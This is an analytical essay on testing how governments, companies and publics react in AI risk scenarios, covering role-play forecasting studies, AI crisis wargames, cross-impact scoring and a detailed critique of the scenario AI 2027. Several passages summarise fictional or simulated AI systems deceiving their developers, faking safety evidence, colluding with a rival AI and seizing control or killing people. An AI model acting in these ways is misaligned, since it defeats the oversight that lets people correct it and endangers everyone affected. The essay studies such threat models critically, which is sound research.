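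Changing one thing at a time can miss reactions that work only in combination. For example, a rule requiring human approval does little if the operators are untrained, and training them does little if nobody has to consult them, but the two together might prevent the disaster. A pair of changes is worth testing whenever one seems to need the other. Twenty marks give 190 pairs, so for long scenarios readers may want help from role-play or from a matrix that scores how events affect each other.

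Sometimes the ending stays the same no matter which reactions the reader tries. The writer may have shown that the AI would win whatever people did, in which case the argument is about the technology, as Bensinger's is. Or the writer may be giving the AI a new ability each time someone finds a way to stop it. To tell these apart, the reader can allow the AI only abilities that the story has already established or that follow from its stated rate of progress. If the AI needs another ability to defeat the approval law, the law would have changed the ending.

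### Does the check only measure the reader's politics?

A reader who favours strict regulation may find it absurd that ministers do nothing for two years, while one who distrusts governments may think it the most realistic part of the story. If their marks follow from these opinions, the procedure only makes what they already believed look methodical. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) quotes the scholar Selin, who wrote that scenarios are in the end "always selective and political", and there is no reason to think that a reader's marks are less so.

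The marks depend partly on plain facts about the text, which limits the problem. People of any party can check whether the author gives a reason for the parliament's silence. Judging whether the reason is good enough, or what the parliament could have done, is more political. It therefore helps to record these judgements separately, for example by marking one passage "no reason given" and another "reason given, but I doubt it".

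It also helps to have several readers mark the text independently and then compare their marks. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of a secure future*, a study of technology in policing and security, similarly tried to limit personal bias by having each researcher judge alone whether two developments could happen together before the group settled its differences by consensus. Readers who discuss a story before marking it may all adopt the view of the most confident speaker. For AI scenarios, it would be better to publish the individual marks as well, because a consensus can hide a disagreement that the scenario's author ought to know about.

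An outsider can help too. For *A Scenario Analysis for Implementing Immunocastration as a Single Solution*, a study of alternatives to castrating piglets, an external expert with more than 35 years of experience reviewed the scenarios. The expert checked whether the trends and the combinations of outcomes were consistent, as in Schoemaker's first two tests. Someone who has worked in a ministry or an insurance company could check the reactions in a story about AI.

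Agreement needs a measure that allows for luck. Suppose two readers examine 40 points in a scenario where an actor could have reacted. One marks 12 as unexplained inaction, the other marks 10, and eight of the marks coincide. They then agree on 34 points out of 40, counting the 26 that neither marks, which is 85%. But readers who placed the same numbers of marks at random would agree on about

(0.30 × 0.25) + (0.70 × 0.75) = 60%.

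Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. So these two readers agree fairly well, though less well than you might think from the 85%.

High agreement means little if the readers all think alike. Five AI safety researchers might mark the same twelve points because they share a low opinion of politicians. A better panel includes people who disagree about regulation, and a few who know how the relevant institutions work but have no strong views on AI. If supporters and opponents of regulation both mark the insurer's silence, politics probably isn't the reason, though it might be if only the supporters mark the missing law.

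Another way to expose a bias is to change the names. Half the readers could get a version with a passive American government and the other half one with a passive Chinese government, or the governing party could change from left to right. Some differences in judgment would be justified, because countries have different laws and records. But if readers accept four weeks of silence from one party and find the same silence absurd from the other, the difference comes from their views of the parties.

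## Testing assumed reactions with role-play and cross-impact scoring

Several readers can correct for each other's political biases, but they are still guessing what a minister or an insurer would do. In role-play, people act these parts, and their decisions replace the guesses. Cross-impact balance still relies on guesses, but divides them into many small judgements that other people can check and change one at a time.

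### Predicting real decisions by acting them out

Around 1999 the New Zealand power company Contact Energy wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state-owned generator. Its executives played the managers of the various companies in simulated trading. The results contradicted the executives' beliefs so strongly that they ignored the results, and one manager later said that the role-play had "already foretold the future". *Role Playing*, a review of the method, describes a similar case in which American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail, but the president chose it anyway.

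Anyone can collect such stories after the event, so Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, ran a proper comparison using six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each conflict, he wrote or borrowed descriptions of the situation and of each role, along with a list of possible decisions. He counted a forecast as correct if it matched what the real people had decided.

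Green obtained forecasts in three ways. Some people, mostly students, read the material and picked the most likely decision. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Other people, also mostly students, each took one role, met the other characters and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two players represented the union, two represented the management and one played a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator if they hadn't settled within half an hour.

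The comparison drew on 207 forecasts from unaided judgement, 99 from 21 game theorists and 158 from role-plays with 933 players. Much of the data on four of the conflicts came from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher. These are the percentages of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand money from a government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
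| A manufacturer proposes a sales partnership | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company decides what to do about a criticised drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

A manager who ran several role-plays and trusted the majority would have been right in five of the six conflicts. Most of the game theorists' modest lead over unaided judgement came from the drug company case. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) left that case out because its role-players all belonged to one side. Without it, the game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, while role-play was still right 61% of the time.

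In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts relying on their own judgement with 169 by novices. The experts were little better than the novices, and neither group was much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate than the rest. This suggests that asking a former official whether a scenario sounds right is a weak test of it.

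This also casts doubt on the part of the procedure for checking a narrative that asks what each actor sees, wants and can do. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested a very similar method by asking people to think about how each party to a conflict would view it. About a third of the resulting forecasts were correct, hardly more than guessing would produce. When groups acted out the same nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones. The four questions can still show that a writer has forgotten an actor, but a reader's own answers about what that actor would do don't deserve much trust.

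Critics of the original study, including Ido Erev and Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better with certain types of conflict. In *Role Play Works*, Green responded by looking for types that game theorists had chosen to forecast. His follow-up used eight conflicts, three of them new. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (Green, 2004) reports that game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32% and role-players 62%. Game theorists no longer had the small advantage over unaided judgement that they had in the original study, though role-players still had a large one.

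The several hundred forecasts are still weaker evidence than their number suggests. Everyone who forecast the nurses' dispute read the same description, so if it gave away the answer, it did so for all of them. It is more cautious to count by conflict. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts, which would happen by chance once in 64 times if the methods were equally good. It beat the game theorists in five of the six, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Green and Armstrong also did nearly all of this research themselves.

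Two of the conflicts resemble AI scenarios most. In the artists' protest, a government gave in to public pressure, and role-players predicted this only 29% of the time, their worst result. Most of the other role-plays of the protest ended in something similar, so role-playing predicted the direction of the government's reaction better than its strength. The drug company had to weigh its profits against harm to people who weren't in the room. Only 34% of outside judges predicted the board's decision, while 76% of the boards played by students made the same decision. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model after an incident is in a similar position, so outsiders may misjudge it in the same way.

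Structured analogies takes less effort than role-play and has some support. Forecasters list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one is, and predict that the current conflict will end as the most similar one did. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that this method was right 45% of the time, which is better than unaided judgement but well short of role-play. This suggests that comparing AI with the pandemic or the ozone treaty is worthwhile but not enough.

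### Exercises about advanced AI

Exercises about AI that doesn't exist yet can't be scored against what actually happened, as Green's experiments were, because nobody knows how governments will react to it. The exercises can still turn up reactions that a lone writer wouldn't have thought of.

*Intelligence Rising* is a board game about competition to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams representing governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Its creators have tried hard to shorten it, but one of them, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told Axios that "it just doesn't work". An online version was less successful because people lost interest or answered emails.

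*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. Players negotiated international agreements, but these often came under strain, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. So the players representing governments were not sleepwalking, though they reacted by racing as well as by showing restraint. The facilitators' observations are weaker evidence than a count of what each team did.

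The AI Futures Project's exercise is closer to improvised theatre. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon with about a dozen players around a conference table. One played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third everybody who works on AI safety. The narrator played an AI that had gone rogue. The exercise takes the speed of AI development from AI 2027, so it can show how people might react to that speed but not whether the speed is realistic.

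Players of this exercise have also tried changing one actor, as in the last step of the procedure. In one game, the American government was far more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the worried and competent government, and the other human players behaved as people expect them to. China had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. A scenario in which one government becomes worried and competent therefore has to specify which one. But the AI's player draws its goals from a range that includes harmless ones, and two games are too few to separate the effect of the government from chance differences in those goals.

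### What officials did in a simulated crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises with people who have worked in government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players act as the president's most senior security advisers for two hours. A cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are now taking over factories around the world.

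RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In all four, the players wanted to shut down infected systems and cut off critical infrastructure from further attack, quite unlike the government in the blackout story. They also recognised that this would be very difficult for the government. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to switch off some without switching off all, or how to reach the companies that owned them.

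Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war that called for a forceful response, perhaps including moves to deter China around Taiwan. If the culprits were terrorists, they wanted China in a coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong initial guess could make the right response impossible.

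Scenario writers rarely have actors react strongly against the wrong culprit, a response that is neither sleepwalking nor a rescue. The exercise allowed about a week to identify the culprit. OpenAI needed twelve days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and no government had to decide whether to retaliate during that time.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials acting as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the state had paid for and promoted, to carry out cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. Restricting the model would also have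 meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. Then a rival model appeared with similar abilities and few safeguards, which anyone could download and run, and putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

A writer could use any of these obstacles to explain a slow government more specifically than "politicians failed to act". Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, found another obstacle in ten exercises with 119 participants. In the exercises, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players had to judge whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better surveillance for new diseases, which would help against a pandemic from any source but do little to slow AI.

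In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, also co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios but calls its findings preliminary.

### Why the exercises can mislead

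The players are not a fair sample of the people who would decide. Of the 50 in RAND's four exercises, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND invited officials partly because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. A real cabinet would include people who had never thought about rogue AI and might not believe in it. Green's students did well without resembling the characters they played, so the mismatch may matter less than one would expect. But they were arguing about wages and investments rather than whether the threat was real.

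An exercise also begins after much of the response lag is over. The players are already in the room, an expert has briefed them, and a facilitator asks what they want to do. In 2020, Britain's prime minister let forty days pass before chairing the emergency committee, and a two-hour exercise leaves no room for that kind of delay. Every group's wish to act is therefore weak evidence against sleepwalking.

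In exercises that cover several years, a player can announce a new agency in one minute and expect it to work in the next round. The facilitator has to decide whether it does, and that decision may affect the outcome more than anything the players do. A facilitator who believes that treaties fail will make them fail in the game. It would help to have several facilitators judge the same moves independently and see how often they agree.

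Errors also accumulate over a long story. Role-play was right about a single decision roughly 62% of the time. If a scenario depends on five decisions, and the same accuracy applies to each one independently, the chance of getting all five right is

0.62⁵ ≈ 9%.

Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness". His team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios when he wrote this, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once there are enough runs of each scenario. Counts of how often players chose each response would be more useful to scenario writers than lists of what players discussed.

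Language models could play the same crisis thousands of times at little cost, but they may not play it as people would. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to several language models. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and it made no significant difference whether the characters they simulated were pacifists or violent sociopaths. The characters also agreed with each other far too readily, which is a serious fault in role-play because people seem to forecast well when they argue with each other and not when they only think about the roles. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2024, but they won't necessarily react as a real minister under strain would.

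### Scoring how events affect each other

Role-play shows what one group did, but often not which part of the situation made them do it. In *Cross-impact balances* (2006), Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle proposed a way to make the causes explicit. An analyst lists the elements of a scenario, such as government policy or the speed of AI progress, and gives each two or more possible states. Someone then scores how strongly each state favours or hinders every state of the other elements, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours), with 0 for no direct influence.

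To find out whether a particular combination of states holds together, the analyst does the following:

1. Choose one state for each element.
2. For one element, add up the scores that the chosen states of the other elements give to each of its possible states.
3. Check that the chosen state has the highest sum, or ties for it.
4. Do the same for every other element.

The combination is consistent only if every chosen state passes.

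Suppose a story contains fast AI progress and a public incident, and the government can either take no action or adopt a binding rule. Fast progress slightly favours inaction, perhaps because ministers are afraid of falling behind other countries. The incident strongly favours a rule. With invented scores, the sums are:

| Influence on the government | No action | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | +1 | −1 |
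| Public incident | −3 | +3 |
| **Sum** | **−2** | **+2** |
| Strong industry opposition | +3 | −3 |
| **Sum with opposition** | **+1** | **−1** |

Without industry opposition, "no action" scores −2 and the alternative scores +2, so a story with a passive government is inconsistent. With strong opposition, "no action" scores +1 and the alternative −1, so a passive government is consistent. The government's inaction is unexplained in the first case because that story has no cause strong enough to explain it.

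Nothing in this example influences progress, the incident or the opposition, so the test applies only to the government. In a complete analysis, the writer would have to justify the opposition too. Suppose the incident makes it hard for companies to fight regulation in public, which scores −2 for strong opposition and +2 for weak opposition. Fast progress gives companies more to lose, which scores +1 for strong opposition and −1 for weak. Strong opposition then totals −1 and weak opposition +1, so the repaired story now fails on the opposition. If weak opposition has no influence on the government, the consistent story is one in which companies give way and the government adopts the rule. To keep the government passive, the writer now needs a reason for companies to resist at such a bad time, such as an election campaign they are already paying for.

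### How much depends on the scores

A writer who wants a passive government can always get one by choosing suitable numbers, so the scores need testing. Let a be the strength of the incident's influence and b the strength of the industry's, each from 1 to 3, and keep fast progress at +1 and −1. The sum for "no action" is

1 − a + b,

and the sum for the rule is the same number with the opposite sign. Inaction therefore wins whenever b is greater than a − 1:

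| | Opposition 1 | Opposition 2 | Opposition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 1 | No action | No action | No action |
| Incident 2 | Tie | No action | No action |
| Incident 3 | Binding rule | Tie | No action |

With the incident at full strength, lowering the opposition from 3 to 2 gives a tie, so both government policies are consistent. Lowering it to 1 reverses the result. An author who assumes a severe incident therefore has to defend the claim that industry opposition is very strong, not just fairly strong.

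Several people should do the scoring separately. It is more honest to run the calculation for each scorer and publish all the results than to average the scores first. Suppose five people all give the incident a 3 but score the opposition at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average opposition score is 2.2, so "no action" wins by +0.2 to −0.2. But only two of the five would get that result from their own scores, while two would get a tie and one would get the rule.

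A full analysis of eight elements with three states each requires someone to supply 504 scores, and they may become less careful as they go. A computer can then check all 6,561 combinations in moments. However, simply adding the scores misses causes that only work together. The method also doesn't account for timing, so it may find that a binding rule fits the story without showing whether the rule arrives before the disaster. Nor is a consistent combination necessarily a likely one, as the example with several consistent outcomes shows.

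Role-play could supply some of the scores that matter most. For example, a researcher could test how much industry opposition affects a government by writing two versions of the same crisis, one with a powerful lobby and one without, and having ten groups act out each. If eight groups adopted the rule without the lobby and only three with it, that would support a high score for opposition. Luck alone would produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction only about 3% of the time. With six players in each group, the experiment would need 120 people for about an hour, and Green's results suggest that they could be students.

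## AI 2027 checked actor by actor

Role-plays and scoring panels need a team, but one patient reader can apply the six steps for checking a narrative to a published scenario. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, suits this check because it is detailed and dates most of its events to the month. People who could react to the scenario have also read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

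In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is some months behind until February 2027, when Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against the company. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of this, and in October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. An Oversight Committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of American officials and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. A joint system called Consensus-1 replaces both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with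 biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build AI whose reasoning they can read. The United States and China sign a treaty, and a small committee ends up controlling the most powerful AI in the world.

### A forecast with a second ending

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", though a footnote adds that its writers hope it doesn't come true. The scenario is therefore a forecast, and its actors should react as real ones probably would.

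The date is a weaker claim than the title suggests. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the authors' modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were somewhat later. As an example with invented numbers, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance of bringing artificial general intelligence and every other year a smaller chance. 2027 would then be the mode, even though the forecaster was 85% sure that it wouldn't be the year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the group had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. A vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but he thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when each was unlikely.

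The race ending is a forecast, while the slowdown ending is closer to a conditional scenario that assumes a tolerable outcome. The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point, and they found it harder to write. Some of the lucky reactions in the slowdown ending are therefore deliberate, though a reader can still ask how much luck it needs.

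Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July 2026 interview, report that Kokotajlo considers the group's sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal rather than a prediction. A government that behaves unusually well in *Plan A* is doing what the group recommends, so its behaviour does not count as an unearned rescue.

### Who reacts, and how soon

*AI 2027* includes many actors but leaves out several that have something at stake. No American state sues or investigates OpenBrain, and no insurer or shareholder objects to anything. Taiwan, where a single company supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, appears only as a place that China might blockade or invade. Apart from the safety team and the whistleblower, OpenBrain's employees protest only once, to stop the White House from replacing their chief executive.

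The table covers four events and the six main groups of actors. A dash means that the actor reacts, so there is no inaction to explain.

| Event | Actor | What it sees | What it does, and how soon | Is inaction explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 (February 2027) | US government | The theft, almost at once | Joins OpenBrain's security team and attacks DeepCent's computers, within the month | – |
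| | China | The stolen model | Starts getting it to run, within the month | – |
| | OpenBrain | A strange data transfer | Tells the White House and closes most outside connections, within the month | – |
| | Rival US firms | Not stated | Some tighten security in May | No |
| | Public | Not stated | Nothing | No |
| | Other countries | Russia is attempting the same theft; US allies know little | Russia fails; the allies do nothing | Yes: a late start; secrecy |
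| OpenBrain announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini (July 2027) | US government | Tests in which the model helps amateurs to design a bioweapon | Allows the release; tightens chip controls and funds job training in August | Partly: users can't get past the safeguards, but a thief could |
| | China | Details of Agent-3 and Agent-4, from a spy | Seeks an arms-control treaty, about a month later | – |
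| | OpenBrain | The same tests, a week earlier | Releases the model anyway | Yes: competitors are catching up |
| | Rival US firms | Their own products losing | Ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, within the month | – (they fail because the president backs OpenBrain) |
| | Public | A much better AI and fewer jobs for programmers | Disapproves of OpenBrain by 60% to 25% | Partly: job schemes and a stock-market boom |
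| | Other countries | The announcement | Nothing; close allies get limited access to Agent-3 in August | Partly: they know little about the best models |
| A newspaper publishes the memo (October 2027) | US government | Signs that Agent-4 is disloyal | Congress issues subpoenas and the White House sets up the committee, within the month | – |
| | China | The news | Joins calls for a pause, within the month | – |
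| | OpenBrain | The evidence, since September | Proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring, and keeps Agent-4 running | Yes: weak evidence, and DeepCent is two months behind |
| | Rival US firms | The news | Nothing | No |
| | Public | Agent-4, for the first time | Turns strongly against AI, within the month | – |
| | Other countries | How little their ally had told them | Hold summits to demand a pause, within the month | – |
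| OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 (November 2027, race ending) | US government | A Chinese offer of large concessions for a pause | The president refuses; Congress drops out of sight | President: yes, he thinks he is winning. Congress: no |
| | China | Its rival pulling ahead, and evidence that AI may be disloyal | Makes the offer, then goes on racing | No |
| | OpenBrain | Reassuring evidence that Agent-5 has faked | Gives Agent-5 more freedom | Yes: deception |
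| | Rival US firms | Not stated | Nothing | No |
| | Public | The chance of a treaty | Mostly supports talks, but is cheerful by December | Partly: growth and new products |
| | Other countries | An arms race, in 2028 and 2029 | Watch in horror | No |

The governments in AI 2027 pay attention to AI. The Chinese government starts nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, the American government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff, and the Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese datacentres. Most of what governments do before October 2027 speeds up the race or raises the chance of war. Someone who looked only for efforts to slow AI down would wrongly conclude that the scenario leaves out government reactions.

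### Inaction without a reason

China's behaviour in November 2027 is hard to believe when one compares the two endings. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders have already been preparing to invade Taiwan, and they consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. In the race ending they have more to fear. They are three months behind instead of level, the General Secretary is afraid that the AIs are disloyal, and the American president has just refused his best offer. Yet China neither blockades Taiwan nor threatens anyone. The story gives no reason for this, though there could be good ones, such as American nuclear weapons or the fact that a blockade wouldn't affect chips OpenBrain already has.

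Congress drops out of the story at about the same time. It sends out subpoenas in October, and many members call stopping AI their top priority, but by December the most powerful members are using Agent-5 as an adviser. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote to the February events that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. By October the last reason no longer holds, because the memo is public knowledge. Congress might still be too slow to pass a law, but a televised hearing would take only weeks. The race ending never mentions the 2028 presidential election, which takes up several months of the slowdown ending.

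AI 2027 leaves a larger gap in its account of OpenBrain's American rivals. In August 2027 American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain has 20%, so its rivals have 50%. In July they were about six months behind OpenBrain. After that the race ending hardly mentions them, although DeepCent, with 10% of the computing power, builds a system that sees through Agent-5 and bargains with it as an equal in 2028. AI 2027 may assume that six months is too far behind to matter once AI is doing the research, but it would still help to say what happened to the rivals' half of the world's computing power.

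A smaller puzzle is the emergency shutdown system that the government and OpenBrain agree in August to have for any datacentre where suspicious activity is found. Something very suspicious is found in September, but nobody mentions the system again, even to argue that the evidence is too weak to justify using it.

### Rescues that need luck

In November 2027 of the slowdown ending, the president effectively closes the AI projects of five rival companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments, and they get positions in the new organisation. According to an earlier footnote, it would be a political and legal nightmare without the leaders' consent. But the explanation leaves out the shareholders, who lose a fortune and get no seats on the committee. One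 would expect them to sue within days.

The committee is also remarkably restrained. Its members could use their AI to decide the 2028 election, but they agree to give both parties equal access to it. *AI 2027* admits in an appendix that this ending depends partly on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles, and that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. The warning is fair, but readers who stop at the happy ending won't see it.

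Both endings generously assume that people are vigilant enough to catch Agent-4 scheming. OpenBrain's safety team does so with Agent-3's help, and everything in October follows from that. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would have caught it. In that case there would be no memo, no backlash and no vote, and the race ending would arrive with even less resistance.

### Secrecy and speed

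Secrecy explains most of the inaction before October. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, in January 2027 about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, apart from the Chinese spies among them. If each has a 0.1% chance a month of telling the press, the chance that the secret lasts the six months until July is

0.999^(250 × 6) ≈ 22%.

At a fifth of that rate it is 74%. In May, OpenBrain also dismisses some people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will talk, which makes the lower rate more believable. The secrecy is plausible, but the story relies heavily on it. An earlier leak would have given Congress, foreign governments and the public several more months to react.

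"AI 2027" describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. A reaction that took 196 days, as in the Medicare case, would have to start by 18 June 2027 to be in force by the end of the year. The public hears of Agent-3-mini in July and of Agent-4 in October, both too late. This delay is enough to explain why the story has no such law. The president's caution in February needs another explanation, because he already knows about Agent-2 and there are still ten months left. The story gives him advisers from the technology industry who warn against nationalising a profitable company, which seems realistic enough.

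Fast reactions are less reassuring when AI progress is much faster too. In September 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve about fifty times as fast as they would with only human researchers. At that rate, OpenBrain would make about twenty months of normal progress in the twelve days that OpenAI took to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The White House sets up its committee within weeks of the leak, which is quick by the standards of 2026 but slow given how fast AI improves in the scenario.

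### Buterin's objection

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published the best-known criticism of how the actors in AI 2027 react. Kokotajlo reposted it on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) to comment on it. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes powerful enough to remake the economy and kill everyone, while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are now. He argues that the technology that makes the attack possible should also help the victims defend themselves.

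He applies this to the biological attack that ends the story. By 2029 people in the race ending have cures for most diseases. A civilisation like that could presumably also filter its air, kill viruses with ultraviolet light and detect new infections early, so a dozen engineered diseases shouldn't be able to infect nearly everyone unnoticed. AI that finds security holes also lets defenders close them, and people could use their own AI assistants to check what a persuasive AI tells them. Buterin doesn't conclude that fast development is safe, but he worries that stories like this encourage people to let one trusted company or country get far ahead, which would leave everyone else with weaker defences. The slowdown ending gives OpenBrain roughly this kind of lead, with half of the world's AI computing power.

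AI 2027 partly answers this objection, because its defenders do improve but the attacker supplies their defences. Agent-5 and its successor design the medicines, run the weapons and advise the ministers, and could leave out whatever would stop a biological attack. The scenario then needs to explain why everybody buys from a single supplier. Customers, allied governments and armies would need somebody else's AI to protect them, and the obvious sellers are the American rivals, who disappear from the story after July 2027. Their absence largely accounts for the missing defences Buterin points out.

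AI 2027 says its story doesn't depend on an AI that can talk anyone into anything, and would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is a reasonable claim about officials who already want to believe the AI is safe, but less reasonable about a hostile Congress.

The group's later work moves partly towards Buterin's view. Its 2026 proposal, as Axios describes it, would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

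*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) disputes the common view that the United States must race because it couldn't check whether China had slowed down. The paper doesn't review AI 2027, but the scenario is partly consistent with its argument. In the slowdown ending, both countries are already working on ways to verify a treaty in December 2027, and the main obstacle is that neither wants to be seen to give in. The president's refusal in the race ending is likewise a political choice. It is believable, given that the real president told the APEC summit in November 2026 that he opposed global rules on AI.

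### Changing the vote, the rivals and the defences

The committee's vote determines which ending follows, and it is close. If each of the ten members independently votes to continue with probability 0.6, the chance of at least six such votes is about 63%. If public pressure lowers each member's probability to 0.5, the chance falls to 38%, and at 0.4 it is 17%. Real committee members influence each other, so these figures are rough, but even a modest reaction before the vote could decide it. The missing congressional hearing, a few resignations or a threat from an ally might have changed two votes, which would have prevented the race ending. A writer who presents that ending as the more likely outcome should therefore write more about October than about the robot factories of 2028.

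The slowdown ending requires OpenBrain's American rivals to give up their chips after the committee votes to slow down. If they refuse, perhaps because their shareholders go to court, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power against DeepCent's 10%, a twofold advantage instead of a fivefold one, and it has just used up its lead on safety. The American rivals haven't slowed down, and one of them may soon build its own Agent-4. The slowdown ending then fails unless the government can quickly bind every company to the same rule.

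Such a rule may be easier to get than AI 2027 assumes. In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed its message. Fortune (2026) explained that the companies wanted rules that would bind them all at once, and a neutral party to verify any slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Asking for a rule that doesn't exist yet is easy, but the companies are still acting very differently from OpenBrain, whose leaders ask the president why he would stop when he is winning.

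Adding the reaction that Buterin finds missing would change the race ending less. Suppose that from early 2028 other governments build good defences against disease, using AI from OpenBrain's rivals. The biological attack of 2030 might then fail or never happen, since AI 2027 describes Consensus-1 as unusually patient and anxious to be sure of winning. But Consensus-1 also has armies of drones and has captured the most important governments, and defences against disease wouldn't change that. The rivals' AIs might not help either, because if they were trained as OpenBrain trained Agent-4, they could be just as disloyal and join the bargain, as the Chinese AI does. Humans might therefore escape being killed by disease in 2030, but they would still lose control. They would probably keep it only if somebody had built a trustworthy AI before Consensus-1 controlled most of the weapons.

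### Two years of the story against the record

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. For example, the best model scored 74.5% on a test of fixing software bugs, where they had expected 85% by mid-2025. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Later, on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction and that valuations had roughly caught up.

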